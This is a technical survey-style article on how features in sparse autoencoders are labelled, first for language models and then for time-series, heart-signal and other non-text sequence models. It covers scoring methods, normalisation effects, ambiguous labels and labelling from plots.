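# Labelling features in time-series and other non-text sequence models

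## What a feature label is, and how language models came to write them

A neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One common approach is to split them into features, which are patterns that are active on some inputs and inactive on the rest, and to give each feature a label, a short description of what it responds to. For example, one feature might be labelled "French text" and another "the start of a heartbeat". A label is good to the extent that it predicts where the feature will be active on inputs that weren't used to write the label.

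Researchers developed most of the method for labelling features on language models, where a second language model now writes the labels. Similar networks also forecast electricity demand, classify heart traces, and model proteins and DNA. Their features are harder to label, and the methods for labelling them mostly replace a step in the procedure used for text.

### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer in turn adds something to that vector. These vectors are the model's internal activity.

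The simplest thing to label would be a single neuron, which is one of the numbers a layer computes. This often works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks, for example with five features sharing two dimensions. When each feature was rarely present, the networks could store more features than dimensions, and a single neuron then carried part of several features. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

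If the hypothesis is roughly right, the meaningful unit is a direction in the space of vectors, a particular mixture of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for such directions by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The TopK version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) is among the easiest to follow.

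Let $x$ be the vector of length $d$ that the language model computes for one token. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix to get $n$ scores, with $n$ much larger than $d$, then keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the few numbers that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_i$$

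Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of the decoder matrix and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset so that the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector, becomes small over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Each direction $w_i$ is one feature, and its activation $z_i$ measures how strongly the feature responds at that token. Other names for a feature are latent, atom and SAE neuron. The full set of $n$ directions is the dictionary.

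The result is worth examining because only $k$ features can be active. As $k$ approaches $d$, reconstruction becomes trivial, and the directions need not correspond to anything. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for $k$. Older versions have no fixed $k$ and instead add to the loss a penalty on the total size of the activations, which has the side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero.

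Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the internal activity of GPT-4. Some features in any dictionary are dead, which means they practically never activate. The share of dead features reached 90% in some of their runs without countermeasures, and they reduced it to 7% in their largest dictionary. A dead feature has no examples, so nobody can label it. The live features come out of training with numbers but no labels, because nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so a person or a model has to label them afterwards.

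### Describe, predict, score

Before 2023, people wrote these labels by hand. They found the inputs on which a neuron or feature was most active, called its top-activating examples, and looked for what these had in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Researchers later used the same procedure to label sparse autoencoder features.

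It begins with a run of the smaller model over a large body of text, recording the activation of every neuron at every token. For each neuron GPT-4 then receives the top-activating excerpts, with the activations written next to the tokens, and produces a short description. A second call to GPT-4, the simulator, gets the description together with fresh excerpts, without their activations, and has to predict the activation at each token. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the settings as five excerpts of 64 tokens for the description and a scale of 0 to 10 for the predictions. The score is the Pearson correlation between real activations $a_t$ and simulated ones $s_t$ over all tokens $t$ of the test excerpts:

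$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Any check of this form is a describe-and-predict test, which scores a label by how well it predicts activations on inputs not used to write the label.

The choice of test excerpts matters, especially for features that are rarely active. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in ten thousand. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, which leaves no activity to predict. The usual remedy is to mix top-activating excerpts with random ones.

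The first results were poor. In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, that most of these were not very interesting, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. Part of the problem was the neurons themselves. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons in one layer had an average score of 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be explainable averaged 0.718. This is some evidence that directions are a better unit than neurons, although optimising for explainability will naturally produce explainable directions.

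### The same procedure for millions of features

A dictionary may hold millions of features, and simulating activations token by token takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built the version of automated labelling that most later work uses or adapts. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. At that setting, a million labels cost about $200 to write.

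Detection and fuzzing make scoring cheaper by turning the prediction into a yes-or-no question. In detection, the scoring model receives the label and several passages and picks out the ones where the feature is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model determines whether they fit the label. Scoring 100,000 features by fuzzing costs $676 with Llama, against $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. Fuzzing scores also had a somewhat higher rank correlation with human ratings of the labels (0.69, against 0.60 for simulation).

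For one feature studied by Paulo and colleagues, the top-activating examples all involve buffers: physical barriers, chemical buffers and buffers in data processing. The language model used these to write a label about things that separate, shield or protect. The label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues then drew examples from the whole range of activations, including weak ones, and these contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The new label mentioned them, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. So the feature responds to a string of letters at least as much as to an idea, which was not clear from the strongest examples alone.

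A wider sample sometimes leads to a worse label. For a feature that responds to food and leftovers, the top examples led to a clear label that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the mixed examples led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

On the test set, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, and labels for a sparse autoencoder with random weights scored about 0.55. The typical label is therefore informative about its feature but wrong fairly often.

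### How far to trust the scores

A label can score highly and still be flawed in several ways. It can be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The original method gave the label "stop" a high score because the test contained few cases of plain "stop". A label can also correctly list several unrelated triggers. As Zhang and Wang argue, the score then shows that the feature can be described, not that it has one meaning. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels under the strict reading that a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit its label. They found high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

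Sometimes the problem is in the feature itself. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages closely resembling the examples that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages. Human judges found the passages that didn't activate the feature nearly as good a match as real examples, so the passages were probably not the cause.

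The test items can also leak the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. In these runs the wrong examples tended to carry more marks than the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number used on the wrong examples, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without the label, while language models with the label reached 0.838. This undermines the level of the scores more than the idea of judging a label by the predictions made from it. On passages that Chen cut from text at random positions, predictions made from the true label correlated with the activations at 0.331, compared with 0.013 for predictions made from another feature's label. A score is meaningful only when compared with the score that the same items give without the label, and this also applies to any test that replaces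 fuzzing outside text.

A label of this kind describes when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that it does not tell us how the model's output would change if the feature were switched off.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The summariser has to be able to read the examples. One demonstration in Paulo and colleagues' prompt contains the phrase "over the moon", with activations of 5, 6 and 9 on its three words, and the next example contains "till the cows come home". The activations mark the relevant words, and the language model can recognise both phrases as idioms because it was trained on text.

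Labelling a feature also requires common words for whatever its examples share, such as "idiom". OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its method was limited because a neuron might represent a single concept that humans do not understand or have no words for. Barez and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a concept, which requires only that a piece of information be distinct and reusable, whether or not people can name it.

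Both conditions hold often enough for text that researchers rarely discuss them. Researchers can't assume either condition holds for a heart trace, but language models can still label heart-signal features once researchers have prepared evidence from the signal.

### When tokens are not words

The sparse autoencoder's formulas need only one vector $x$ per token, so they apply to any network that processes a sequence piece by piece, whether or not the sequence is text. Many such networks are foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and others reuse for many tasks. Fields differ a good deal in what they treat as a piece.

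| Kind of model | Input | One token |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | A series of measurements, such as hourly electricity demand | Usually a short run of consecutive values; in some models a single value, rounded to one of a fixed set of levels |
| Heart-signal models | An electrocardiogram, often with 12 leads | A short stretch of one lead, or of all leads together |
| Brain-signal models | An electroencephalogram from many electrodes | A short stretch from one electrode, often about a second |
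| Protein models | A chain of amino acids | One amino acid |
| DNA models | A string of the letters A, C, G and T | One letter, or a short group of letters |
| Single-cell models | The activity of thousands of genes in one cell | One gene, with its activity level or rank |
| Speech encoders | A sound recording | One frame, typically about 20 milliseconds |

The short runs in the first three rows are called patches. A ten-second heart trace at 500 samples a second has 5,000 samples in each lead, and each sample is a single voltage. Dividing a lead into patches of 50 samples gives 100 tokens, each covering a tenth of a second, which is less than one heartbeat.

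Signals recorded together, such as the 12 leads, are the channels of the recording, and designers divide them into tokens in different ways. If each lead has its own patches, the recording becomes 1,200 tokens, and an active feature points to a moment and a lead. If one token covers all 12 leads, the recording becomes 100 tokens, and an active feature points to a moment but not a lead. In single-cell models, the tokens are genes, in an order set by the model's designers, so an active feature points to a gene in a cell rather than a moment.

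## Why a signal gives a summariser little to read

The labelling procedure for text gives a language model the examples that most activate a feature and relies on it to identify what they have in common. With signals, the data itself makes this step difficult in several ways that a stronger summariser would not fix. Text labels have some of the same weaknesses, and it is also unclear whether certain forecasters contain many features to label.

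### The examples contain no words

A summariser can get most of what it needs from a text excerpt with the phrase "till the cows come home". For a feature in an electricity forecaster, the excerpt is a run of numbers, such as 600, 650, 740, 860, 950. These could be megawatts, visits to a website or the water level in a reservoir. The summariser can describe the shape of the series, but it has to learn what the numbers measure from another source.

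A single value carries even less meaning than a patch. *EMForecaster* (2025), a paper on forecasting in wireless networks, compares a time point to a letter and a patch to a word or part of a word. But a language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, while patches vary continuously and rarely repeat exactly. *The language of time* (2025) describes word tokens as separate points and patches with the same motif as a continuous cloud. It also reports that when patches are sorted into discrete types, the frequencies of those types roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, with a few very common types and many rare ones. This makes patches statistically more like words, but a summariser still can't look up what a patch means.

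Researchers can print a signal's values as text for a language model, but whether the model can read them is a separate empirical question. They can also plot the signal, but plots often need an expert to interpret them and become hard to read with many channels.

### The same numbers can mean different things

A patch has a fixed number of samples, so its duration depends on the sampling rate. *Chronicle* (2026), which introduces a model for both text and time series, uses patches of 32 samples. The datasets used in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues, 2025) have 144 samples a day for weather, 96 for electricity and 24 for traffic. A 32-sample patch would cover 5 hours and 20 minutes of the weather data, 8 hours of the electricity data and 32 hours of the traffic data.

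A feature that responds to one hump per patch would pick out a change over a few hours in the weather data and something close to the daily cycle in the traffic data. If its top-activating examples came from both datasets, the only accurate label would be something like "one hump in about 30 samples", which would be of little use to a traffic planner.

The cause of an activation can also lie outside the patch, since the vector for one patch contains information from others. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) describes training linear probes on each layer of MOMENT, an open foundation model for time series, to recover known properties of synthetic series. As the model received more of each series, from a quarter to all of it, probes on deeper layers improved more than probes on early layers. A summariser may therefore need most of the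 input window, which is hundreds of values with little indication of which ones matter.

### Normalisation removes the level

Forecasters that work across many datasets usually rescale each input, because one series may run in single digits and another in millions. The most common method is z-scoring, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the input window and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

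$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The series [1, 2, 3, 4] has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.118, so it becomes [−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34]. The series [100, 200, 300, 400] has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of about 111.8, and it becomes exactly the same four numbers. The same thing happens whenever one series is a rescaled and shifted copy of another. If $y_t = a x_t + b$ with $a > 0$, then $y$ has mean $a\mu + b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$, and

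$$\frac{y_t - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} = z_t$$

If the network receives only these normalised values, every feature has the same activation on both series. A feature in such a model therefore cannot detect high load in absolute terms. It could still detect load that is high compared with the rest of the window, because the mean and standard deviation come from the whole window rather than from each patch. MOMENT's window has 512 samples, or about three weeks of hourly data.

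Experiments agree with the algebra. *MOMENT* (2024) reports that the model it introduces captures changes in trend, amplitude, frequency and phase but cannot tell apart series that differ only by a vertical shift. In classification, the level may distinguish two classes, and *FIC-TSC* (2025) illustrates how normalisation can make two classes look more alike.

A forecaster that normalises its input can still predict the right number of megawatts. *Lightweight Channel-wise Dynamic Fusion Model* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to normalise the input, predict normalised future values, and then multiply by $\sigma$ and add $\mu$. The last step restores the level outside the network, so no feature has to represent it.

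Developers accept this loss because the models perform badly without normalisation. Ahmed and colleagues trained four forecasters with several normalisation methods and tested them on datasets withheld from training. The average scaled error was 9.38 on raw inputs and 1.02 when each window was z-scored.

The information lost depends on the normalisation method. The pretrained forecaster Chronos divides by the mean absolute value without subtracting the mean. This still turns [1, 2, 3, 4] and [100, 200, 300, 400] into the same series, [0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6]. But [101, 102, 103, 104] becomes roughly [0.985, 0.995, 1.005, 1.015], while z-scoring would make it identical to the other two. A Chronos feature can therefore respond to the size of the variation relative to the level. If developers instead compute one mean and one standard deviation for a whole dataset, a high window stays high relative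 to the others, and the label "high load" is possible again. Some models also put the lost information back. *Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) mentions one, the Nonstationary Transformer, which injects information from the original series.

Anyone labelling features has to know how the inputs were preprocessed. If a summariser is given raw values and the top examples all come from a large power grid, it may well write "high load". That label could score well on test data from the same mix of grids, although the network never received the load in megawatts.

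### Several labels fit the same examples

Suppose the top-activating examples for a feature in an hourly electricity forecaster are all steep morning rises in load. A typical one runs from 5 a.m. to 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, with loads of 600, 650, 740, 860 and 950 megawatts. At least four labels fit: the load is rising steeply, the load has high variance, it is early morning, or it is a weekday.

Slope and variance are hard to separate for a mathematical reason. If a series follows a straight line that changes by $b$ per sample, its variance over $n$ samples is

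$$\sigma^2 = \frac{b^2 (n^2 - 1)}{12}$$

With five samples this is $2b^2$. The best-fitting line through the example rises by 91 megawatts an hour, which accounts for 16,562 of the total variance of 16,840, or 98%. A steep rise always has high variance, so collecting more steep rises cannot show whether the feature detects the rise or the variance. The hour and the weekday correlate with steep rises because many people get up and start work at similar times on working days.

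To separate the labels, a researcher needs cases where they make different predictions:

| Test case | "Steep rise" | "High variance" | "Early morning" | "Weekday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise on a weekday evening | Active | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Steep fall late on a weekday evening | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Nearly flat load early on a weekday public holiday | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Active |
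| Steep rise early on a Saturday | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |

Each label predicts a different column of results. Combinations are also easy to identify, because a feature that requires both a steep rise and an early hour would be active only on the Saturday case.

Some of these cases will be rare in the records of a single grid. A researcher could construct them, for example by reversing a patch in time, which turns a rise into a fall without changing the variance, but the edited signal may be unlike anything in the training data. If the forecaster receives only values and no timestamps, it can infer the hour only from the daily cycle earlier in the window, so testing "early morning" means changing the preceding days.

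This ambiguity affects published results. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on PatchTST, a widely used forecaster that treats patches as tokens, and compared the features with simple measures of shape. Of four features they picked for high correlations, two correlated with absolute slope (0.74 and 0.72) and two with volatility (0.60 each). Slope and volatility overlap so much within a patch that a feature may not be detecting the measure it correlates with most.

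### Many patterns have no agreed name

Cardiologists have named the parts of a heartbeat, but few other signals have such a detailed vocabulary. Methods that assign a word to every patch tend to produce vague words. *Bridging Temporal and Textual Modalities* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing cloud failures in which a language model replaces each patch with a single word, and the paper's examples are "stable" and "steady". *LLM-PS* (2025) assigns each patch the word with the most similar vector in a language model. Such a method returns a word even when none fits, and a label like "steady" fits too many patches to predict where a particular feature is active.

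A fixed list of technical terms is more precise but leaves much out. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) could not match 82.8% of features in Chronos to any of ten named patterns. Some of these may respond to patterns that nobody has named, but the matching was also crude, so the figure does not measure how many do. Liu and Xie caution that their own hand-designed shape measures may miss domain-specific meanings.

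Even a property with an established name may not correspond to a single direction. Pandey and colleagues' probes recovered trends and level shifts well, but had much more trouble with frequency and time-warping (the local stretching or squeezing of a wave), though all four have textbook names.

### Text labels share part of the problem

Top-activating examples are not reliable for text either. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events, and those from the novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and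 bags. Each of these three groups suggests a clear label, but the labels are unrelated.

To find out how common this is, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but they found a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions too. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6.

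Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to geometry. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the source. Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four sources, far more than chance would produce. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend.

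Signals probably make this illusion stronger. Forecasting windows often overlap, so a feature's ten strongest examples may all show the same moment. In their case study, Liu and Xie guarded against this by rejecting examples that overlapped or lay fewer than 16 time steps apart. Drawing examples from several datasets would also guard against it.

Tian and colleagues found that a feature may also miss many inputs that fit its label. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new passages from 15 short examples, without seeing the label, so an inaccurate label could not distort the result. Of the 82 well-labelled features that missed at least half of these passages, 23 missed at least four fifths. In the blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

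The problem is worse in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a feature is active, was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of a million. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped responding when they shortened the passages to ten tokens on either side. The features that stopped responding also show that features in language models can depend on distant context.

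Ambiguous examples, missing context and missing names therefore also occur with text, but researchers can investigate them more easily there. They can ask a language model for ten more passages like the examples, and any reader can judge the result. For a heart trace, somebody first has to decide whether "like the examples" refers to the shape, timing or height of the wave, which is what the label was supposed to specify.

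### There may be few features to label

All of this assumes that the model contains many separate features. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) questions this assumption for forecasting models. Yıldırım trained small, single-layer versions of PatchTST, with widths of 16 to 128, separately on eight standard benchmarks covering weather, electricity, traffic, exchange rates and the condition of power transformers. On most of the benchmarks, these models forecast about as well as the published three-layer version.

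Yıldırım then trained sparse autoencoders on the middle of the feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each patch separately. The dictionaries had 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the block has neurons. The error of forecasts made from their reconstructions differed by only 0.214% on average between the smallest and largest dictionaries. If the block stored many overlapping features, the largest dictionary should have recovered some that the smallest missed, and its forecasts should have been better. Multiplying the activations of the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by about 0.031 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

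On the four transformer datasets, removing the whole block changed the error by at most 8.3%, so its features had little to contribute. The electricity data give a better test, because removing the block there raised the error by as much as 131%. Even in that setting, the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary added 3.28% to the error and the one from the largest added 2.89%. Dictionary size made more difference on traffic at one forecast length, where the larger dictionary reduced the added error from 2.99% to 1.23%. The abstract also describes large parts of the bigger dictionaries as inactive, but the results show this only for traffic, where 55% to 66% of features were dead at three of the four forecast lengths. Elsewhere the share was 7% or less.

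The study covers one place in one small architecture, with one random seed per configuration. A model without superposition could still have features, and individual neurons might be the right thing to label. A bigger worry for labelling is that the model may compute something close to a weighted sum of past values. Yıldırım points out that DLinear, a single-layer linear model, matches many transformers on these benchmarks. A weighted sum has no parts that switch on for some inputs and off for others, so there would be no detectors to describe.

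Other work on pretrained forecasters gives mixed support. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, found that the input vectors of time-series models occupy far fewer dimensions than those of a language model. They compressed Chronos to use 81% less memory with no loss of accuracy. However, the number of dimensions in use grows with depth, and even a few dimensions can hold many features through superposition.

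There is also evidence that some features affect forecasts. When Liu and Xie removed selected features that followed a shape measure and were shared across variables, PatchTST's forecasts changed 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as when they removed comparison features that were active about equally often. However, their autoencoders needed more than 200 active features per patch, which is above the usual range for text and makes each feature a smaller part of the explanation. Mishra removed 392 features one at a time from the much larger Chronos, and each removal made the forecasts worse.

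The doubt therefore applies mainly to small forecasters trained on standard benchmarks. Yıldırım suggests that brain and heart recordings may require richer representations, but did not test this. For a small forecaster, comparing forecasts from a small and a large dictionary is a quick check before labelling the features in either.

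## Reading features by eye: plots, many channels and domain experts

The simplest alternative to labelling features with a language model is to have a person who knows what the signal measures write labels from plots of the top-activating examples. Some of the first studies of features in time-series models work this way, much like early studies that labelled language model features by hand.

### A model that recognises nine speakers

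Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, studied a small transformer that identifies which of nine men is speaking. The benchmark, JapaneseVowels, has 270 training series and 370 test series, each a short vowel recording with 12 channels and 25 time steps. The channels are coefficients from linear prediction analysis, which summarises the frequency content of a moment of sound in a few numbers. The model classifies 97.57% of the test series correctly, so its internal activity must carry much information about the voices.

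Kalnāre and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the feed-forward block in the first of the model's three layers. For a given feature and time step, they ranked the test series by activation and plotted the highest-ranked ones. Their main example is feature 15 at step 22, where the strongest activation was 0.635. All the top series belong to speaker 8. In the plots, channels 2, 5 and 9 peak together around step 22 while channel 7 dips, and Kalnāre and colleagues suggest that the feature has specialised in this pattern.

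The paper describes the pattern as recurring across multiple speakers, but each class in this dataset is one speaker. The top series are therefore repeated utterances by the same man, and they would resemble each other whatever the feature responded to. The label "speaker 8" fits them as well as "peaks in 2, 5 and 9 with a dip in 7". Distinguishing the two labels would require series from other speakers with the same peaks, or series from speaker 8 on which the feature is inactive, and the paper shows neither for feature 15.

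In a second example, the model misclassified one of two series from speaker 2. It classified series 33 correctly with almost complete confidence, but assigned series 44 to speaker 3 and gave speaker 2 a probability of only 10.72%. In series 33, features 78 and 85 are sharply active at particular steps. In series 44 that combination is missing, and feature 41, often active for speaker 3, is active instead. Perhaps the model detected something typical of speaker 3 in speaker 2's voice.

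Kalnāre and colleagues describe how to test this kind of explanation by raising one feature, decoding the result, putting it back into the model and checking whether the prediction changes. They did not run this test. Their causal experiments were on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between time steps. Copying the first layer's attention activity from series 33 into series 44 raised the probability of the correct speaker by 0.89. This shows that the first layer's attention activity carries useful information, but not that any of the plotted features carries it.

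### Labels such as "green on top"

*Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), the bachelor's thesis the paper is based on, lists some of the labels in their original wording in its appendix.

| Feature | Step | Speaker | Notes on the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 9 | Blue on top, then purple, with orange always at the bottom |
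| 5 | 22 | 8 | "Green on top", then blue and purple; "Red line rises prominently" |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | Purple and blue dominate; orange is not the lowest |
| 5 | 20 | Ambiguous | Similar for speakers 7 and 8; also a series from speaker 1 that the model took for speaker 8 |
| 74 | 22 | 3 | Strong activations, with no description of the signal |
| 51 | 24 | 9 | Strong activations, with no description of the signal |

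The plotting software assigns the colours. Green is channel 2, so "green on top" means that channel 2 has the highest value, and the label becomes useless if somebody redraws the plot in other colours. Labelling the feature "channel 2 has the highest value" is not much better, because few people could say what a high value of that coefficient sounds like.

Feature 5 goes with speaker 9 at step 23, speaker 8 at step 22 and speaker 7 at step 21. It may detect one brief event that occurs at different times for different speakers. It may also respond to both shape and position, because the model adds a learned vector for each time step to its input. Or the series may have been ranked separately at each step, in which case some series would rank at the top of every step even if the feature was barely active there. The plots are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the appendix doesn't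 give the feature a single label, which a describe-and-predict test would need.

The notes for feature 5 at step 22 also resemble the description of feature 15 at the same step. Both point to speaker 8, with channel 2 high and channel 5 rising. The two features may be similar, or the notes may just describe what speaker 8's recordings usually look like at that step.

Liu and Xie guard against part of this problem with an atlas of 12 PatchTST features. For each feature, it shows four strongly activating patches in blue and, for comparison, patches with almost no activation in red. A reader can reject any label that also fits the red curves. PatchTST handles one variable at a time, so every example is a single line. But the red curves may differ from the blue ones in many ways at once, so a patch that looks like the blue ones but doesn't activate the feature would be a more informative comparison.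 The printed panel shows four of the 12 features, and Liu and Xie call it illustrative. They also warn that top-activating examples do not show whether a feature is coherent across variables, follows the strength of a pattern or affects the forecast.

### From 12 channels to 135

Kalnāre and colleagues say their methods are labour-intensive and depend on domain expertise, and that time-series features lack the clear meanings that words have. Kalnare adds that real series often have hundreds of dimensions, and asks how anyone could systematically work out which ones matter. The JapaneseVowels dataset was convenient partly because people can still follow its 12 channels.

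Twelve channels is probably near the limit for the plots in that study, which draw every channel as a coloured line in one panel. There are other ways to draw a recording, but a reader can miss something in each of them.

| Display | What it is good for | What a reader can miss | With 135 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid lines | Seeing which channel is highest and which move together | Lines behind other lines; small movements on a shared scale | A tangle, with far more lines than distinguishable colours |
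| Small multiples, one panel per channel | The shape of each channel | Whether events in distant panels coincide | 8 pixels per panel on a screen 1,080 pixels high, compared with 90 for 12 channels |
| Heatmap, one row per channel | Activity that spreads over many channels | Fine shape, such as a notch in a wave | Readable if related channels are in neighbouring rows |
| Aligned average of many examples | What the examples share | Differences between examples | Still 135 averages to draw |
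| Activation overlay, with the trace coloured by activation | When the feature is active | Which earlier or later part of the signal caused it | Shows the moment, but not always the channel |

Averaging a feature's top examples can hide what they have in common. Suppose a feature responds to any sudden jump, and half of its top examples jump up by one unit while the other half jump down by one. The average is flat, and a reader would conclude that the examples have nothing in common. Imprecise timing can also obscure a pattern. If a heart-signal model uses patches of a tenth of a second, the activation locates an event only to within that interval. The main spike of a heartbeat lasts about that long, so averaging patches can blur it badly.

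The speaker model combines all 12 channels into one vector per time step, so an activation overlay for feature 15 would mark step 22 but no particular channel. Kalnāre and colleagues picked out channels 2, 5, 7 and 9 by eye.

With more channels, a reader is also more likely to find a pattern by coincidence. Suppose that in any plot a channel is equally likely to peak, dip or do neither, independently of everything else. The probability that a given channel peaks in all of five plots, or dips in all of them, is

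$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{2}{243} \approx 0.008$$

and the probability that at least one of $C$ channels does so is $1 - (1-p)^C$. This is 9% for 12 channels and 67% for 135. With 135 channels, then, two out of three sets of unrelated recordings would contain a channel that seems to follow a rule. Real channels are correlated, which lowers the figure, but top-activating examples also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the feature, which raises it. Researchers can measure the effect by mixing in sets of random recordings without telling the reader which are which, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with sentences.

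### Maps of a whole model

Researchers can also map a model's representations in a single plot instead of plotting examples for each feature. Santamaria-Valenzuela, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Decoding Latent Spaces* with three sizes of MOMENT, using a visual analytics tool called DeepVATS. The tool slides a window along a series, takes the model's vector for each window and projects it to a point on a plane. When a user selects a group of points, the tool highlights the matching stretches of the original series. If windows with the same pattern formed a distinct cluster, a person could label the whole cluster at once. Such a cluster is a region of the model's vector space rather than a feature, but interpreting it takes the same work.

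Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues used four synthetic series and one real one, all with structure they already knew, and the clusters were mostly untidy. One synthetic series has four segments, but the smallest model's map showed five interlaced clusters that separated only one of the segments. The two anomalies in another series were visible, but each appeared in several clusters. No map showed a clear trend. The models did best on short patterns, and the largest model separated most peaks from flat stretches in the real series.

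Further training on the real series reduced error by up to 22% for the small model, 10% for the medium one and 4% for the large one, but on most series the maps hardly changed. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues also compared MOMENT with the tool's original model, which has 457,000 parameters, compared with 38 million for the smallest MOMENT. The original model was less accurate, with a squared error of 0.37 against about 0.10 for MOMENT, but anomalies were easier to find on its map.

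The researchers made these judgements by inspecting the plots themselves. It is also hard to tell whether a pattern missing from a plot is absent from the model or was lost when the projection reduced hundreds of dimensions to two. Trends were more likely lost in the projection, since Pandey and colleagues could recover them from MOMENT's internal activity with linear probes. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues themselves propose trying other projections.

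### Experts and their error rates

Interpreting even a clear plot takes domain knowledge. As Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues point out, the same change in shape may be an anomaly in a machine but ordinary in a share price. A cardiologist can also replace "the line stays high after the spike" with an established term, and knows which variations between patients to ignore. For heart traces, expert labels seem like an obvious standard for judging everything else.

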